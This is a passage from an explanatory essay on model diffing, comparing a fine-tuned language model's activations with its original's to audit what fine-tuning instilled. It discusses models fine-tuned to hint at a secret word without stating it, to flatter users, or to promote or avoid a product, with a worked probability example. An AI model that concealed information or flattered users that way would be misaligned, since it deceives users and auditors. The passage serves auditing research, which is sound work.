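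So the 91% applies to models that are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about their own collection, in which developers deliberately used narrow fine-tuning to instil each behaviour. A tendency that emerged gradually from varied training might be much harder to find.

Comparing two models also helps with text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested unmodified verbalisers on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, but the verbalisers could have guessed it from the hints in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the verbaliser the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. This recovered the word for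 most of the models, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt, when there were no hints to read. Both models had received the same text, so the difference had to come from the fine-tuning.

The method was better at detecting a broader tendency to misbehave than a comparison based only on conversation, but worse than the best other ways of comparing models.

### Why a change is better evidence than a feature

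An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison can add. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model was trained for X, such as flattering users. A feature for flattery appears in 90% of models trained to flatter, but also in 60% of others. A recognisable *change* in how the model represents flattery, compared with the model it was fine-tuned from, appears in 70% of models trained to flatter and 2% of others. Out of 1,000 models, 100 were trained to flatter and 900 were not:

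| Evidence | Models trained to flatter | Other models | Chance that a model with this evidence was trained to flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a feature for flattery | 90 | 540 | 90/630, about 14% |
| Its representation of flattery has changed | 70 | 18 | 70/88, about 80% |

Finding the feature raises the probability that a model was trained to flatter only from 10% to 14%, because most models that have it were never trained to flatter. The change appears in fewer of the models trained to flatter, but it is much better evidence because it is rare in other models.

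A model may develop a feature for flattery just by learning to predict text, since plenty of ordinary text contains flattery. The feature may even reflect the autoencoder used to find it more than the model, since autoencoders with randomly fixed parts can score about as well as fully trained ones. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps to separate what fine-tuning added, because both models share the features that come from pretraining.

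The 80% depends on the change appearing in only 2% of the other models. Barez and colleagues warn that methods that learn a dictionary of features for two models can wrongly report that a feature belongs to only one of them. A feature's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning, making an old feature look new. If such errors made the change appear in 20% of the other models, there would be 180 false alarms, and the 80% would fall to 28%.

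Broader training could also lower the 70% rate at which the change appears in models trained to flatter. With the original figures, finding no change reduces the probability that the model was trained to flatter from 10% to about 3%. If varied training data lowered the rate to 10%, finding no change would reduce that probability only to just over 9%, so an auditor would learn very little from it.

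Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's is correlational in the sense that nobody alters an activation. But fine-tuning the model was itself an intervention, and the original serves as the control. If both models are given the same text and nothing else about the set-up differs, the fine-tuning caused any difference in their activations. A correlational finding can therefore be good evidence of how a model was trained, though the presence of a feature in a finished model usually is not.

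Researchers still need to intervene to find out whether the model uses what has changed. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that is found only in the fine-tuned model. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model relies on the feature, or that the original couldn't be steered towards confessing. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, both compare models and intervene on them. Their method looks for directions that differ between two models, and in ten fine-tuned models it found directions that caused the new behaviour and could be used to reduce it.

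Even a change that the model uses may not reveal what the developers wanted. The false-fact models carried traces of their subject, but a model trained to recommend a product and one trained to avoid mentioning it might both carry traces of the product. In the Russian answers example, the training data encouraged something nobody wanted. The comparison is evidence about what training did, so it bears more directly on selected-effect function than on designer function.

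Researchers can also compare models without looking inside them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe how two models' answers differed. This method worked about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and typically found more abstract differences. So some of the benefit comes from just having the earlier model. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, however, the activations added a great deal to what agents learned by prompting both versions.

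An outside auditor may have only the finished model, with no earlier version to compare it to. Even a developer with every version can use the comparison only to find what changed between them. If a model learned to flatter users during pretraining, the version from just before fine-tuning would already do so, and the developer would have to compare checkpoints from earlier in training.
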